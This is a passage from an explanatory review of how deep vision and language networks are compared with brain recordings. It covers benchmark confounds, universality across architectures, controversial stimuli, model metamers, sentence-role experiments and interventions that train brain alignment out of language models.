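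After fitting the regression on most of the images, they tested it on 168 pairs that showed the same object in the same pose on two different backgrounds. The network processed either the image the monkey had seen or the same object on the other background. If the regression had relied on the object, swapping the background should have made little difference, but it more than halved the explained variance in the four networks they tested.

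This undermines the use of the score as a measure of object recognition. The match is still real, because the monkeys' neurons must have responded to the backgrounds too, or swapping them would not have lowered the score. The brain and the network share information about the scene, but less of it concerns objects than the benchmark's users assumed. Malhotra and Bowers add that texture could explain some of the remaining score, since people recognize objects mainly by shape while most networks rely on texture, a difference researchers can show with specially designed images.

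### Changing the architecture or the task

Chen and Bonner (2025), in *Universal dimensions of visual representation*, asked whether the parts of a network that resemble the brain depend on the network's design. They assembled three sets of networks, varying one feature within each. The first contained 20 copies of a convolutional network with different random starting weights. The second contained 19 networks with different architectures, including transformers, all trained to classify the same photographs. The third contained nine networks with the same architecture but trained on different tasks, such as naming objects, detecting how far an image had been rotated, and solving jigsaw puzzles. They also included 20 untrained networks for comparison.

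They split each layer's activations into principal components and gave every component two scores:

universality = median of r(component, other network), over all the other networks in the set

brain similarity = mean of r(component, person), over eight people

Each r is the correlation between the component's actual values and the values a regression predicts from either another network's activations or one person's fMRI responses to the same 872 photographs. The fMRI regression predicts the network from the brain, the reverse of the usual encoding model.

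Most of the more than 200,000 components scored near zero on both measures, meaning they were peculiar to one network and absent from the brain recordings. A small group scored high on both. Almost no components were similar to the brain but missing from other networks, though a particularly brain-like architecture or task should have produced such components.

| What differed within the set | Number of networks | Correlation between universality and brain similarity | The same, controlling for how much each component varies |
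|---|---|---|---|
| Starting weights | 20 | 0.61 | 0.29 |
| Architecture | 19 | 0.65 | 0.40 |
| Task | 9 | 0.68 | 0.32 |
| Starting weights, no training | 20 | 0.84 | 0.50 |

The untrained networks had the highest correlation, but their shared components were much less similar to the brain than those of trained networks. Random filters respond consistently to photographs, particularly to broad patterns of light and dark. The shared components in the late layers of trained networks instead grouped images into meaningful categories such as people, food, animals and sports.

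When Chen and Bonner kept only the five or ten most universal components of each trained network, its RSA score with the visual cortex did not fall, and on average it rose slightly. This supports their view that the usual similarity scores mostly reflect features that many networks learn. But universal components also tend to be the ones that vary most, and RSA, like CKA, gives little weight to components that vary less, even if they matter for what a network does. *Representation Biases* (2026) warns that networks represent some features more strongly than others and that this can bias comparisons with brains.

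The team also kept only each filter's strongest response in the image and discarded where that response occurred. This made features easier to compare but may have hidden a difference between architectures. Chen and Bonner don't claim that architecture and task are irrelevant. Many components had middling scores on both measures, and the networks within each set still differed in how well they matched the brain.

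Other studies show that the task can affect how the match is organized across layers. *Diverse task-driven modeling of macaque V4 reveals functional specialization towards semantic tasks* compared networks trained on a range of tasks with recordings from V1 and V4. For most tasks, the layer that matched V4 was deeper than the one that matched V1, consistent with the order of the two areas in the brain. The same layer matched both areas in untrained networks and in networks trained to detect edges, solve jigsaw puzzles or find vanishing points. *Comparison of deep neural networks to spatio-temporal cortical dynamics* (Cichy, Khosla and colleagues, 2016) had earlier found that a network's stages followed the brain's order only after training on real-world categories, although its architecture also mattered.

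A network may not need hierarchical representations to predict the brain. In *Brain-optimized deep neural network models of human visual areas learn non-hierarchical representations*, St-Yves, Allen and colleagues (2023) trained networks directly on fMRI responses from V1 to V4 instead of on a visual task. The resulting representations did not form a hierarchy.

Xu and Vaziri-Pashkam (2021), in *Limits to visual representational correspondence*, compared 14 convolutional networks with human fMRI data using RSA. The networks could fully capture the brain's lower-level representation of real-world objects, but not its higher-level representation of them. For artificial objects, they could not fully capture either level. The pattern was similar across architectures and types of training, and with or without recurrent connections, which feed later activity back into earlier processing.

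### Changing the size, the amount of training and the images

Chen and Bonner mainly compared networks trained on similar photographs, so the similarity of the training images could explain why the networks converged. In a preliminary check, they compared networks with the same architecture and task but different training images, such as objects, faces or places. These networks still shared some components, which were again the most similar to the brain.

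Raugel, Szafraniec and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test at Meta, reported in *Disentangling the Factors of Convergence between Brains and Computer Vision Models*. They trained eight versions of DINOv3, a vision transformer that learns from images without labels. They then fitted encoding models to fMRI recordings from eight people and MEG recordings from four, all made while the people looked at photographs.

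Training made a large difference. The average correlation across voxels was 0.03 before training and 0.09 afterwards for the largest network, which has 7 billion weights, and the best voxel reached 0.45. Size mattered less. Four smaller networks trained on the same 1.7 billion images scored as follows:

| Network | Weights | Average correlation with fMRI |
|---|---|---|
| Small | 21 million | 0.096 |
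| Base | 86 million | 0.101 |
| Large | 300 million | 0.105 |
| Giant | 1.1 billion | 0.107 |

A fiftyfold increase in size raised the score by about 11%. The gain was larger in the frontal areas the team examined than in early visual areas such as V1. The largest network's score of 0.09 is lower than that of the smallest network in the table, so the two sets of averages are probably not directly comparable.

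To isolate the effect of the images, Raugel and colleagues trained three copies of the 300-million-weight network on 10 million images each. One copy received ordinary photographs, another satellite images, and the third microscope images of cells. All three became more similar to the brain with training, but the copy trained on photographs ended with significantly higher similarity scores, including in V1. The researchers suggest this is because photographs are closer to what human brains have been exposed to.

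Their explanation is plausible, but the volunteers also looked at ordinary photographs during the recordings. A network trained on satellite images may represent a photograph of a dog poorly because it was never trained on similar images. It would then predict anyone's response to the photograph poorly, whatever that person's visual experience. Showing the volunteers satellite and cell images would help separate the effect of the brain's experience from that of the test images.

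Models also seem to predict brain responses better when trained on varied images than on a narrow set. *Computational models of category-selective brain regions enable high-throughput tests of selectivity* compared copies of one architecture trained on different sets of images. Copies trained on varied objects or places predicted responses in brain areas selective for faces, bodies or places better than a copy trained only on faces, and all the trained copies did far better than one with random weights.

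Raugel and colleagues report that network size, length of training and type of image also interact, and that the largest networks matched the brain best after long training on ordinary photographs. They used one family of networks with one objective, so they could not test whether a different objective would change these results.

### A brain whose architecture is known

Nobody knows exactly how the brain computes, so experiments with real recordings cannot check whether the highest-scoring network is the right one. Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, avoided this problem by replacing the brain with another artificial network. They treated its activations as recordings, scored several candidate networks against them, and checked whether the highest-scoring candidate had the same architecture as the network that replaced the brain.

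The six candidates were three convolutional networks, a recurrent network, a transformer and a "mixer", which alternately combines information across features and across patches of the image. Each architecture also took a turn standing in for the brain, usually with different starting weights from the candidate of the same design. Conditions were much better than in neuroscience, since the stand-in's activations contained no noise and the correct architecture was always among the candidates.

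Ridge regression picked the right architecture for most layers but the wrong one for several. It matched some layers of ResNet18, a convolutional network, most closely to the recurrent network CORnet-S. A neuroscientist who got the same result for a brain area might have wrongly concluded that the area relied on recurrent connections. CKA always ranked the right architecture first when the researchers sampled 3,000 units from each layer, although other candidates sometimes came close. The right architecture's lead grew when they used every unit.

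To measure how clearly the correct candidate stood out, Han and colleagues calculated an identifiability index:

index = (score of correct candidate − average score of the others) / (score of correct candidate + average score of the others)

If the correct candidate scores 0.80 and the others average 0.60, the index is 0.20/1.40, or 0.14. It is zero if the correct candidate scores no higher than the average of the others. The index was higher for photographs and images of objects than for images of texture and noise, even in early layers, and it generally rose with depth. Natural images that the networks had not trained on worked as well as images of the kind they had trained on.

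Scientists usually want to identify a general principle rather than the exact network, such as whether the brain uses convolution or attention, the operation transformers use to combine information from different places. Han and colleagues compared 12 convolutional networks with 14 transformers, this time leaving out the exact architecture that stood in for the brain. The CKA scores of the two classes did not differ significantly for seven layers of a convolutional ResNet, seven layers of a transformer and one layer of another convolutional network. With regression, the scores did not differ significantly for six, one and three layers of these networks, respectively. Even where the class averages differed, the scores of individual networks overlapped so much that testing only a few could point to the wrong class.

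Real brain recordings separated architectures just as poorly. Han and colleagues scored convolutional networks and transformers on Brain-Score, and the scores for areas V2, V4 and IT had standard deviations below 0.03. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, predicted the monkey brain about as well as it predicted another copy of AlexNet, or slightly better. If a network predicts its own architecture no better than it predicts the brain, a higher brain score can't help much in finding the right architecture.

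These results help estimate how often a network with the wrong mechanism would score well, which the probabilistic defence of the inference from brain to model had left out. Suppose a scientist initially thinks there is a 20% chance that a network shares some mechanism with the brain, and that 90% of networks with the mechanism reach a high score. If only 10% of networks without it also do so, a high score raises the chance to 69%. If 80% of them do, it raises the chance to only 22%. The percentages are invented, but near-ties between such different architectures suggest that the second case is closer to the truth for claims about architecture.

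Han and colleagues found that the measures identified the correct network most of the time, and more natural images and recordings from more neurons should help. They recommend designing images that different architectures would respond to differently, and examining the brain's anatomy independently of the scores.

### Convergence on the same world

If architecture and task matter so little, something else must make networks resemble each other and the brain. In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) propose that the cause is the world itself. They treat a photograph X and a caption Y as records of different properties of the same underlying reality, Z. On this view, a network that models photographs and one that models text both have to capture the structure of Z, so their representations should become more alike as the networks improve. The name comes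 from Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only the shadows that real things cast on a cave wall. A similar idea in AI alignment holds that many kinds of learner will settle on the same natural abstractions.

The hypothesis concerns the similarities a network assigns to pairs of inputs, which RSA and CKA also compare, rather than the activations themselves. To compare a vision network with a language model, Huh and colleagues used pictures from Wikipedia and their captions. For each picture, they found its nearest neighbours according to the vision network and its caption's nearest neighbours according to the language model. The alignment score is the average share of neighbours that the two lists have in common. If each list has ten items and two appear on both, the score for that picture is 0.2.

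Language models that were better at predicting text agreed more closely with vision networks, and better vision networks agreed more closely with language models. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on a wider range of tasks were more similar to each other than those that did poorly.

Huh and colleagues suggest why networks with different designs might learn similar representations. Every task rules out some representations, so fewer representations can support a hundred tasks than ten. Larger networks can also express more functions, so the best one is more likely to be among them. If many networks find the same optimum, they will end up with similar representations.

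They likewise suggest that the match with brains may result from similar tasks and data. To support this, they cite Antonello and Huth's argument that general features, rather than any particular task, explain the match, and a 2022 study in which Conwell and colleagues found that training data play a large role.

Different senses may capture different information, which limits how far networks can converge. Touch, for example, can reveal an object's shape but not its color. Language models could also acquire human-like representations more directly. People write captions about what they see and sort things into categories that suit them, so a model trained on their text could learn those categories without having converged on reality independently.

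Later evidence fits a limited version of the hypothesis. Chen and Bonner found that networks with different architectures and tasks share some components, and that these are the components most similar to the brain. But most components were not shared, so the networks converge only on a small core, which dominates measures such as RSA. Raugel and colleagues found that networks trained on satellite or cell images were less similar to the brain than one trained on photographs, as one would expect if the networks had seen different parts of the world. The hypothesis also implies that this gap should shrink as networks and datasets grow. Their study did not test this, because it compared the image types at only one network size and with 10 million images each.

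### Shared content and untested learning

If brains and language models converge because they learn about the same world, we can reasonably expect a good model and a person to represent many of the same things. Findings about people that depend only on what is represented then become more likely to apply to the model. The convergence does not make findings about transfer and interference more likely to apply, because learners with different learning rules can arrive at the same representation.

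Suppose two learners estimate what share of birds can fly, in a place where 80% of the birds they meet do. One keeps an exact average of its observations. The other moves its estimate a tenth of the way toward each new observation. After 1,000 birds, the first learner's estimate is 80%, and the second's is close to that. Both then meet ten penguins in a row. The first learner's estimate falls to 800/1,010, or 79%. Starting from 80%, the second's falls to 0.8 × 0.9¹⁰, or 28%. Comparing their estimates before the penguins arrived would have revealed almost nothing about how much new observations would change what each had learned.

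Some of the visual evidence shows that a good match doesn't require a particular way of learning. In Han and colleagues' comparison, VOneNets predicted V1 best, and their designers had built known properties of V1 into them. Yamins and colleagues predicted IT well with networks whose designers had searched for good settings, including the ranges of the random filter weights. Neither children nor language models learn this way. Chen and Bonner suggest building the universal components into networks before training. Such a network might match the brain as well as one that had learned the components, despite acquiring them differently.

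Raugel and colleagues provide the best evidence that brains and models might learn in similar ways. They measured how much training DINOv3 needed before its score for each brain area reached half its final value. The score reached that point first for early visual areas and last for frontal areas, and the delay correlated with an area's distance from V1 (r = 0.91). Areas with longer delays also expand more between infancy and adulthood (r = 0.88), are thicker (0.77), respond more slowly (0.71), and contain less myelin, the insulation that speeds up signals between neurons (−0.85). Raugel and colleagues suggest that the order in which a network acquires its representations may partly model the order in which the visual brain develops.

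However, the analysis included at most 15 areas. Properties such as thickness, speed and myelin also tend to change together from sensory to frontal areas, so the four results are not independent confirmations. Almost any learner might acquire simple features such as edges before complex ones such as faces, because the complex ones depend on the simple ones. All the brain recordings came from adults, as the researchers acknowledge, so the study compares a network's training with the adult brain instead of with a child's learning. Recordings from children at different ages could test the order of learning directly.

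## Testing on stimuli where brain and model could disagree

A brain and a network that work differently can still respond similarly to thousands of photographs or sentences, because many features of ordinary material occur together. A dog in a photograph has both a dog's outline and a dog's fur, so a system that relies on outlines and one that relies on fur will both label it "dog" almost every time. Their labels will differ only on an unusual picture, such as a dog's outline filled with feathers.

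Accurate models are especially hard to tell apart. Two models that each classify 99% of a set of images correctly can disagree on at most 2% of them, because they disagree only when at least one is wrong. Golan, Raju and Kriegeskorte (2019) point out in *Controversial stimuli* that the more accurate of two networks may also be the less human-like one. They imagine a network that distinguishes pets from wild animals by traces of the camera, since owners often photograph pets with phones while professionals photograph wildlife with better equipment. On ordinary photographs, this network could be more accurate than one that relies on the animals' appearance.

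Graded responses, such as brain activity, have the same problem. Suppose one system responds in proportion to feature u and another in proportion to feature v. Their responses will correlate exactly as strongly as u and v do across the stimuli. If u and v correlate at 0.9 in everyday text, so will the two systems' responses, even though the systems respond to different features. If researchers choose stimuli in which u and v are uncorrelated, the correlation between the responses falls to zero, and if u is high wherever v is low, it becomes negative.

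### Swapping the roles in a sentence

In everyday text, sentences with similar meanings also tend to contain similar words. Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2026), in *Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations*, separated the two with 108 handwritten sentences in six sets of 18. Each set started from a base sentence, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director", which the researchers altered in several ways:

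| Change | Example | Shared words | Similarity of meaning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Details added | The base sentence plus "begrudgingly", "awkward" and "up from the basement" | Moderate | High |
| Verb replaced | The cameraman sold the equipment to the director | Moderate | Moderate |
| Roles swapped | The director brought the cameraman to the equipment | High | Moderate |
| Roles swapped and verb replaced | The director sold the cameraman's equipment | Moderate | Low |

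The 108 sentences form 5,778 pairs. The 918 pairs that combine two sentences from the same set of 18 are the demanding ones, because their sentences share many words whether or not they mean the same thing. The other 4,860 pairs combine sentences from different sets, which any system that recognizes words can tell apart.

Thirty people read every sentence, most of them four times, in a 7-tesla fMRI scanner, which has a much stronger magnet than an ordinary hospital scanner. The researchers occasionally asked them questions to check that they were paying attention. They then used RSA to compare how similar the sentences were to one another in the brain with how similar they were in several models, correcting for differences in sentence length.

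The simplest model averaged the static embeddings of a sentence's words, so it ignored their order. The transformer result was an average over five models. A third model compared two sentences role by role, after GPT-4 had labelled the parts of each, such as the verb, the agent who acts and the thing acted on. When the cameraman and the director trade places, this model compares "cameraman" with "director" in the agent's role, so the similarity drops. A fourth model represented each sentence as a graph of how its parts relate.

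When Fodor and colleagues used all 5,778 pairs, every model correlated positively with the language network, and word averaging and transformers differed by only 0.001. The results were different for the 918 within-set pairs. The table also shows how well each model matched similarity ratings from about 500 people recruited online.

| Model | Brain, within-set pairs | Human ratings, within-set pairs | Human ratings, all pairs |
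|---|---|---|---|
| Word averaging | −0.204 | 0.437 | 0.510 |
| Transformers | −0.045 | 0.661 | 0.564 |
| Role-based | 0.070 | 0.683 | 0.461 |
| Graph | 0.047 | 0.533 | 0.416 |
| GPT-4, asked to rate each pair | – | 0.838 | 0.616 |

Word averaging correlated negatively with the brain data because it rated sentences with swapped roles as nearly identical, while the brain responded to the two versions quite differently. Transformers did better than word averaging but worse than the role-based model, as the team had predicted before collecting the data.

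Even the best brain correlation, 0.070, corresponds to only about half a percent of the variance, although single-person fMRI data are so noisy that no model could have scored very high. A bigger problem is that the human ratings were highly consistent from one group of raters to another, yet their correlation with the brain data was about zero. If the brain measure captured what the sentences meant to people, the ratings should have matched it well. Fodor and colleagues suggest that the tasks were too different, because the raters compared sentences side by side while the people in the scanner read one at a time. Whatever the reason, transformers scored badly on a measure on which people's own judgments also scored badly. Transformers matched the ratings nearly as well as the role-based model did.

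The choice of models also limits the result. The five transformers were ERNIE 2.0, SentBERT, DefSent, AMRBart and an OpenAI embedding model, text-embedding-ada-002. The most recent model in a separate analysis was the version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, which also had negative correlations from its fourth layer on. All these models are much older than the leading models of 2026, and GPT-4's ratings show that a more capable model can take account of who did what. The team had no access to GPT-4's activations, though, so its internal similarities could be closer to the brain's or just as far away. The fMRI recordings are public, so anyone can run the same test on a newer model with open weights.

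### Overall similarity and available information

A model could use word order correctly without giving it much influence on the overall similarity of its activations. Denning, Guo and colleagues (2026) tested for this in *Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* They wrote 94 base sentences in which either person could plausibly have done the action, such as "The lawyer saved the author", and made four versions of each:

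| | Active | Passive |
|---|---|---|
| Same roles as the base | The attorney rescued the writer | The author was saved by the lawyer |
| Opposite roles | The author saved the lawyer | The attorney was rescued by the writer |

The models tested were BERT, the smallest GPT-2, the 7-billion-weight Llama 2, and the 8-billion-weight Persimmon. In all four, "The lawyer saved the author" was closer to "The author saved the lawyer", which means the opposite, than to "The author was saved by the lawyer", which means the same. About 120 people rated the sentence with the same meaning as closer.

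The passive version adds the words "was" and "by", while the swapped version keeps the same words, so the models could have been responding to shared words alone. Denning and colleagues therefore wrote another 1,200 sentences about giving, using 12 structures, including "It was the milk that the man gave the woman." Sentences with the same roles sometimes shared more words than sentences with opposite roles and sometimes fewer. Overall similarity still depended mostly on structure. In three of the models, sentences with the same roles were more alike than sentences with opposite roles only when their structures differed in one respect.

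The team then looked for information about roles anywhere in the activations. For each layer, they trained a linear classifier on ten of the 12 structures to decide whether two sentences had the same roles, and tested it on the other two. They repeated this for all 66 ways to leave out two structures. Guessing would be right half the time, and most layers scored below 60%. The fifth layer of GPT-2 did best, but its accuracy ranged from 33% to 100% depending on which structures they left out.

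Attention heads gave a clearer result. These are the parts of a transformer that determine how much each word's activation draws on every other word. A classifier trained on the attention pattern of one head in BERT was right 79% of the time, almost regardless of how much the two structures differed. In most sentence structures, this head made the verb draw more on the agent than on the person acted upon. BERT had therefore learned to identify roles, but this only weakly affected its overall representation of a sentence.

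The attention heads provide some support for applying human findings that depend only on whether roles are available, but the overall similarities count against applying findings that depend on which sentences people treat as alike, such as findings about what people confuse. Denning and colleagues also conclude that any brain activity predicted from these models' hidden layers probably does not reflect roles.

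They excluded models further trained on human feedback because they wanted to know what a model learns from word prediction alone, so their results provide little evidence about chatbots. They also did not directly compare the human ratings with the models' similarities, because ratings, unlike activations, are answers to a question. It might be fairer to ask the model to rate the sentences too, as Fodor's team did with GPT-4.

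### Looking for disagreement in ordinary stories

Researchers who don't know where a model and a brain differ can start with ordinary text and look for the sentences where the model predicts brain responses worst. In *Divergences between Language Models and Human Brains*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2025) fitted encoding models to predict MEG recordings of people reading chapters of a Harry Potter novel from GPT-2 XL's representations of the text. They tested on continuous stretches of held-out text, which avoids the problem of shuffled splits. They then gave GPT-3 the 100 worst-predicted sentences and 100 well-predicted ones, and it proposed descriptions of how the two groups differed. A second language model checked each description against other sentences.

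Many of the top descriptions concerned emotion, tension or conflict between characters. The team grouped them into social and emotional intelligence, and physical common sense (knowledge of how everyday objects behave). The evidence for physical common sense is thinner and comes mainly from a description about characters interacting with their environment, which narrowly missed statistical significance. Complex grammar also ranked near the top, but the researchers did not pursue it. When they repeated the search with one person listening to other stories, only one of the top ten descriptions reached significance.

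Zhou and colleagues then tested the explanation by training GPT-2 XL further on questions about people's feelings and, separately, on questions about practical tasks, such as what to do with butter after boiling it. Both versions predicted the brain recordings better than the original at most sensors between roughly 50 and 300 milliseconds after a word appeared. The improvement at around 200 milliseconds was larger for words that human raters had marked as social or physical. The new versions were no better at predicting the text of the novel, so general language ability can't explain the improvement.

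This supports the view that the original model lacked some relevant knowledge. But outside that time window, the version trained on practical tasks predicted brain responses less well than the original at almost every sensor, which missing knowledge alone does not explain. Like any regression from model to brain, the method also detects only what the brain has and the model lacks.

### Images that a network cannot tell apart

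Researchers can find out what a network ignores by generating different stimuli that the network represents as identical. Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call these "model metamers" in *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*. The term comes from the study of color, where two physically different mixtures of light can look the same to a person.

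They ran a photograph through a network and recorded its activation at one layer. They then started from random noise and adjusted the pixels until the new image produced nearly the same activation. Every later layer in these networks depends only on the earlier ones, so matching one layer also matches everything after it, including the network's answer. If the network ignores the same differences that people ignore, people should recognize the new image as the same kind of object.

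People could usually recognize the images that matched early layers. Many of the images that matched late layers looked like noise, and people choosing among 16 categories did little better than the 6% they would get by guessing. This happened with all ten vision networks in the main experiments, including five trained on larger datasets. Recognition declined in the same way for two speech networks when people tried to identify a word in matching sounds. Networks trained without labels also failed the test. Changes to training or design made the images more recognizable, but never as recognizable as photographs.

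Three of the first five vision networks ranked first, second and fourth on a benchmark of neural prediction at the time. Some changes that made metamers easier to recognize did not improve neural prediction, so metamer recognition and neural prediction measure different things. A benchmark of natural images rarely contains two images that differ only in ways that don't affect a network's response.

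Feather and colleagues also found that if people couldn't recognize one network's metamers, other networks usually couldn't either. Much of what a network ignores is therefore specific to that network. This fits Chen and Bonner's finding that most of a network's components are unique to it.

Passing this test would show that a network doesn't ignore differences that matter to people, but the network could still react to differences that people can't see, as when a tiny change to a photo of a panda makes a network call it a gibbon. Testing for that requires images that people can't tell apart. One method, *MAME*, searches for such metamers using feedback from human observers.

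### Shape, texture and controversial images

Another approach is to make two familiar cues conflict. In work that began in 2018, Geirhos and colleagues created images such as a cat's outline filled with an elephant's skin. People usually saw a cat, while the standard networks of the time usually answered "elephant". Ordinary photographs would not have revealed this difference, because shape and texture usually agree in them. Training a network on images with altered textures made it rely more on shape. Some later networks, trained on much larger and more varied image collections, also favour shape more than the early ones did. Reliance on texture was therefore partly a consequence of training, and a result from 2018 can't establish what a current network does.

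An experimenter who makes shape and texture conflict must already suspect that they matter. Golan and colleagues removed this requirement by letting the models choose the images. Take two networks, A and B, and two digits, 7 and 3. Write p_A(7) for the probability that A gives to the presence of a 7 in an image. The image's controversiality is

c = min{ p_A(7), 1 − p_A(3), p_B(3), 1 − p_B(7) }

The score is high only if A is confident that the image shows a 7 and not a 3, while B is confident of the opposite. For example, if A gives 0.95 to 7 and 0.04 to 3, and B gives 0.10 to 7 and 0.90 to 3, the score is min{0.95, 1 − 0.04, 0.90, 1 − 0.10} = 0.90. If both networks are confident that the image shows a 7, the score is close to zero. The researchers started from noise, adjusted the pixels to raise the score, and kept the images that scored at least 0.75. People can't agree with both networks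 about such an image, so their answers must count against at least one.

The team compared nine models of handwritten digit recognition, selecting 20 controversial images for each of the 36 possible pairs. They added 100 ordinary digits and asked 30 people to rate how likely each image was to contain each digit. When both networks in a pair had only learned to assign labels, the images were often meaningless to people, which was evidence against both networks. The model that best predicted the human ratings had instead learned what images of each digit look like, and classified a new image by estimating which digit was most likely to have produced it. A second experiment with small photographs also favoured a model that had learned the distribution of images as well as their labels. No model fully explained the human responses.

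These differences are much clearer than the near-ties between architectures on Brain-Score. The nine models differed in several ways, so the experiment can't fully isolate the effect of what each model had learned to do. Golan and colleagues did rule out the possibility that the best model did well only because it used a separate network for each digit, since giving an ordinary classifier the same arrangement did not make it more human-like.

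### Bowers and colleagues' criticism

In *Deep Problems with Neural Network Models of Human Vision*, Bowers, Malhotra and colleagues (2022) argue that researchers have relied on the wrong kind of experiment. Most studies measure how well a network predicts responses to a varied set of images. Bowers and colleagues favor controlled experiments, which change one thing and compare the results. For example, an experiment might show people photographs and line drawings of the same objects to find out how much people rely on texture and color to recognize them.

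A benchmark score can obscure what a controlled experiment found. In 2021, Geirhos and colleagues published a study in which they altered images in 17 ways, partly to find out how networks recognize objects. Brain-Score includes these data but averages over all 17, so a network that does badly on line drawings can make up for it in the other conditions.

Bowers and colleagues want "severe" tests, a term they take from the philosopher Deborah Mayo for tests that a model would probably fail if it were wrong in the relevant way. A post on the blog Error Statistics, *Severe testing of deep learning models of cognition (ii)* (2026), describes an example. A network classified objects as well as people did until the experimenters reversed the arrangement of an object's parts, so that the part on top was underneath. People changed their answer because they had relied on the arrangement, but the network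 did not, because it had relied on the parts, which had been enough during training. The post also quotes critics who partly blame peer review for rewarding experiments that emphasize similarities.

The 2022 article's strongest claim is that deep networks account for "almost no results from psychological research". In a published reply, Golan, Taylor and colleagues (2023) argue that networks are a language for expressing hypotheses, which implies that a failure counts only against the network that failed. Op de Beeck and Bracci (2023) similarly defend networks as a general framework for psychological modelling that can represent human cognition broadly as well as individual findings.

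Other replies accept more of the criticism. Slagter (2023) argues that a true model of human vision must treat perception as active and guided from the top down, not as the processing of images by a network that starts with no knowledge. Linsley and Serre (2023), in *Fixing the problems of deep neural networks will require better training data*, report that networks are departing further from human strategies as they grow larger and more accurate, and propose new training methods. This seems to conflict with the later networks' greater reliance on shape, but a network can become more like humans in one respect and less like them in another.

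The critics acknowledge that networks can identify objects in photographs, which psychological models of vision generally can't do, although those models explain many experiments. Neither kind of model does everything a model of human vision should, so there is a good case for continuing to study networks. The replies are also right that one failure does not refute the whole approach.

But someone who wants to apply a finding about humans to a model is relying on that particular network, so its failures matter even if a better network might avoid them. The same reasoning applies to critics, because the failures of GPT-2 or a 2018 image classifier are weak evidence about a 2026 model.

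### Building a test for a human finding

Suppose, in an invented example, psychologists found that people extend facts about anatomy from one animal to another according to how closely the animals are related. Told that whales have a certain enzyme, people think cows are more likely than sharks to have it. To test whether a language model does the same, a researcher first needs a rival explanation that would produce the same answers on ordinary examples. The model might instead extend facts between animals that often appear in the same texts. Testing it on robins and sparrows wouldn't distinguish the two explanations, because the birds are related and also often appear together.

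| Pair of animals | Related? | Often in the same texts? | Extend the fact, if by kinship | Extend the fact, if by shared texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robin and sparrow | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Whale and cow | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Whale and shark | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| Whale and sparrow | No | No | No | No |

Only the middle two rows can distinguish between the explanations, so the test needs many pairs like these. A researcher can use a biology textbook to judge which animals are related, but should measure how often their names appear together in a large collection of text. The enzyme should have a made-up name, or the model might answer from something it has read. If there is no obvious rival explanation, the researcher can run several models on a large pool of candidate questions and keep the ones they disagree on most, as in the experiment with digits.

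People should answer the same questions, because the original finding may not hold for these animals or this wording. Their answers also show how much agreement to expect, since a model can't match people consistently on questions that divide them. The test should include a simple baseline too, such as static word embeddings. If the baseline passes, the questions don't separate kinship between animals from their appearing together in texts, and a language model's success would prove little.

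The researcher should also decide in advance what to measure. The invented finding is about people's answers, so the obvious comparison is with the model's answers. If a finding concerns how people represent animals, the researcher should examine the model's activations, checking both their overall similarities and whether a classifier can recover kinship from them. In Fodor and colleagues' study, transformers matched brain data poorly and human ratings of the same sentences fairly well, and GPT-4's ratings matched the human ratings better still. A researcher who chose the measure after seeing such results could defend almost any conclusion.

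Testing a finding about learning requires a further change, because the stimuli that could make people and models disagree are lessons. To test far transfer, a researcher could train a model on one skill and test it on two others, one with similar vocabulary but a different method, and one with the same method but different vocabulary. A model that learns mainly the wording should improve on the first, and one that learns the method should improve on the second. If the model improves on the skill it practised but on neither of the others, that is what the human finding would lead us to expect for distant skills.

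## Intervening on the model and on the brain

Carefully chosen stimuli can show where a model and a brain disagree without changing either one. Intervening means changing one of them and measuring the effect. A barometer's needle falls before a storm, but pushing it down doesn't bring rain. Similarly, the features that let a model predict brain activity could have no effect on the model's abilities. If they do matter, removing them should damage those abilities. If a model has the right features, researchers should also be able to use it to find sentences that raise or lower activity in someone's brain.

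Toneva (2026), in *Transforming AI models into useful model organisms*, describes how removing information from a language model exposed a false match with the brain. Language models trained only on text can predict activity in the auditory cortex, which processes the sounds of speech. Words with more letters usually have more sounds, so a model that represents word length can predict this activity without representing sound. When Toneva's group removed word-length information from a text model, it no longer predicted activity in the auditory cortex. The result was easy to interpret because the group had removed one known feature. Most interventions remove many things at once, so the conclusion depends heavily on what researchers compare the altered model with.

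### Training the match out of a model

Merlin and Toneva (2026), in *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, trained language models to predict the brain badly while still predicting words well. They started with BERT, the smallest GPT-2 and a Llama model with 1 billion weights. To each they attached two small output layers. One predicted words, and the other predicted fMRI recordings of people reading the same text. A component called a gradient reversal layer sat between the second output layer and the model, flipping the sign of the training signal on its way back. The output layer therefore learned to predict the brain, while the model learned to withhold whatever information the output layer was using. The combined training objective was

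L = 0.1 · L_language + 10 · L_brain

where L_language is the error in predicting words and L_brain is minus the squared correlation between predicted and recorded responses. Squaring is necessary because a strong negative correlation would reveal as much about the recordings as a strong positive one.

The recordings came from eight people who read a chapter of a Harry Potter novel and six who read 11 stories from a radio show, *The Moth Radio Hour*. Merlin and Toneva trained separate models for each person and tested them on held-out, continuous sections of text. As controls, they put other copies through the same procedure with the fMRI images in scrambled order. They compared a model with its control only if the model predicted the brain significantly worse and the two did not differ significantly at predicting words. For BERT and the Harry Potter chapter, the models for six of the eight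 participants met these conditions.

The team then ran both models on more than 200 linguistic datasets. In each, a classifier predicted a property from the model's activations, such as whether a verb agrees with its subject. A model "won" a dataset if it did significantly better than the other. Overall, the control models won significantly more often than the brain-misaligned ones. The difference was also significant for BERT and Llama separately, with both sets of recordings. For GPT-2, it narrowly missed significance on the Harry Potter data (p = 0.055), and the results were inconsistent on the radio stories, where the training had significantly reduced brain prediction for only three of the six people. Averaged over all models and recordings, the misaligned models did worse in syntax, semantics, discourse, reasoning and morphology, but none of these differences was significant.

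Merlin and Toneva conclude that alignment with the brain is necessary to preserve linguistic competence. The experiment supports a narrower claim, because its control doesn't separate the effect of losing brain alignment from the effect of losing information about language. Scrambled recordings have no consistent relationship to the text, so the control models had little to unlearn. Real recordings vary with word length, topic, grammar and anything else that affects a reader's brain, and the misaligned models had to discard some of that information. A model that loses information about grammar will do worse on tests of grammar, whatever signal it was trained not to predict. A stricter control would train a model to stop predicting some other signal that it initially predicts as well as the recordings, such as the loudness of an audiobook of the same text. If that reduced linguistic competence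 as much, the result would not be specific to brain alignment.

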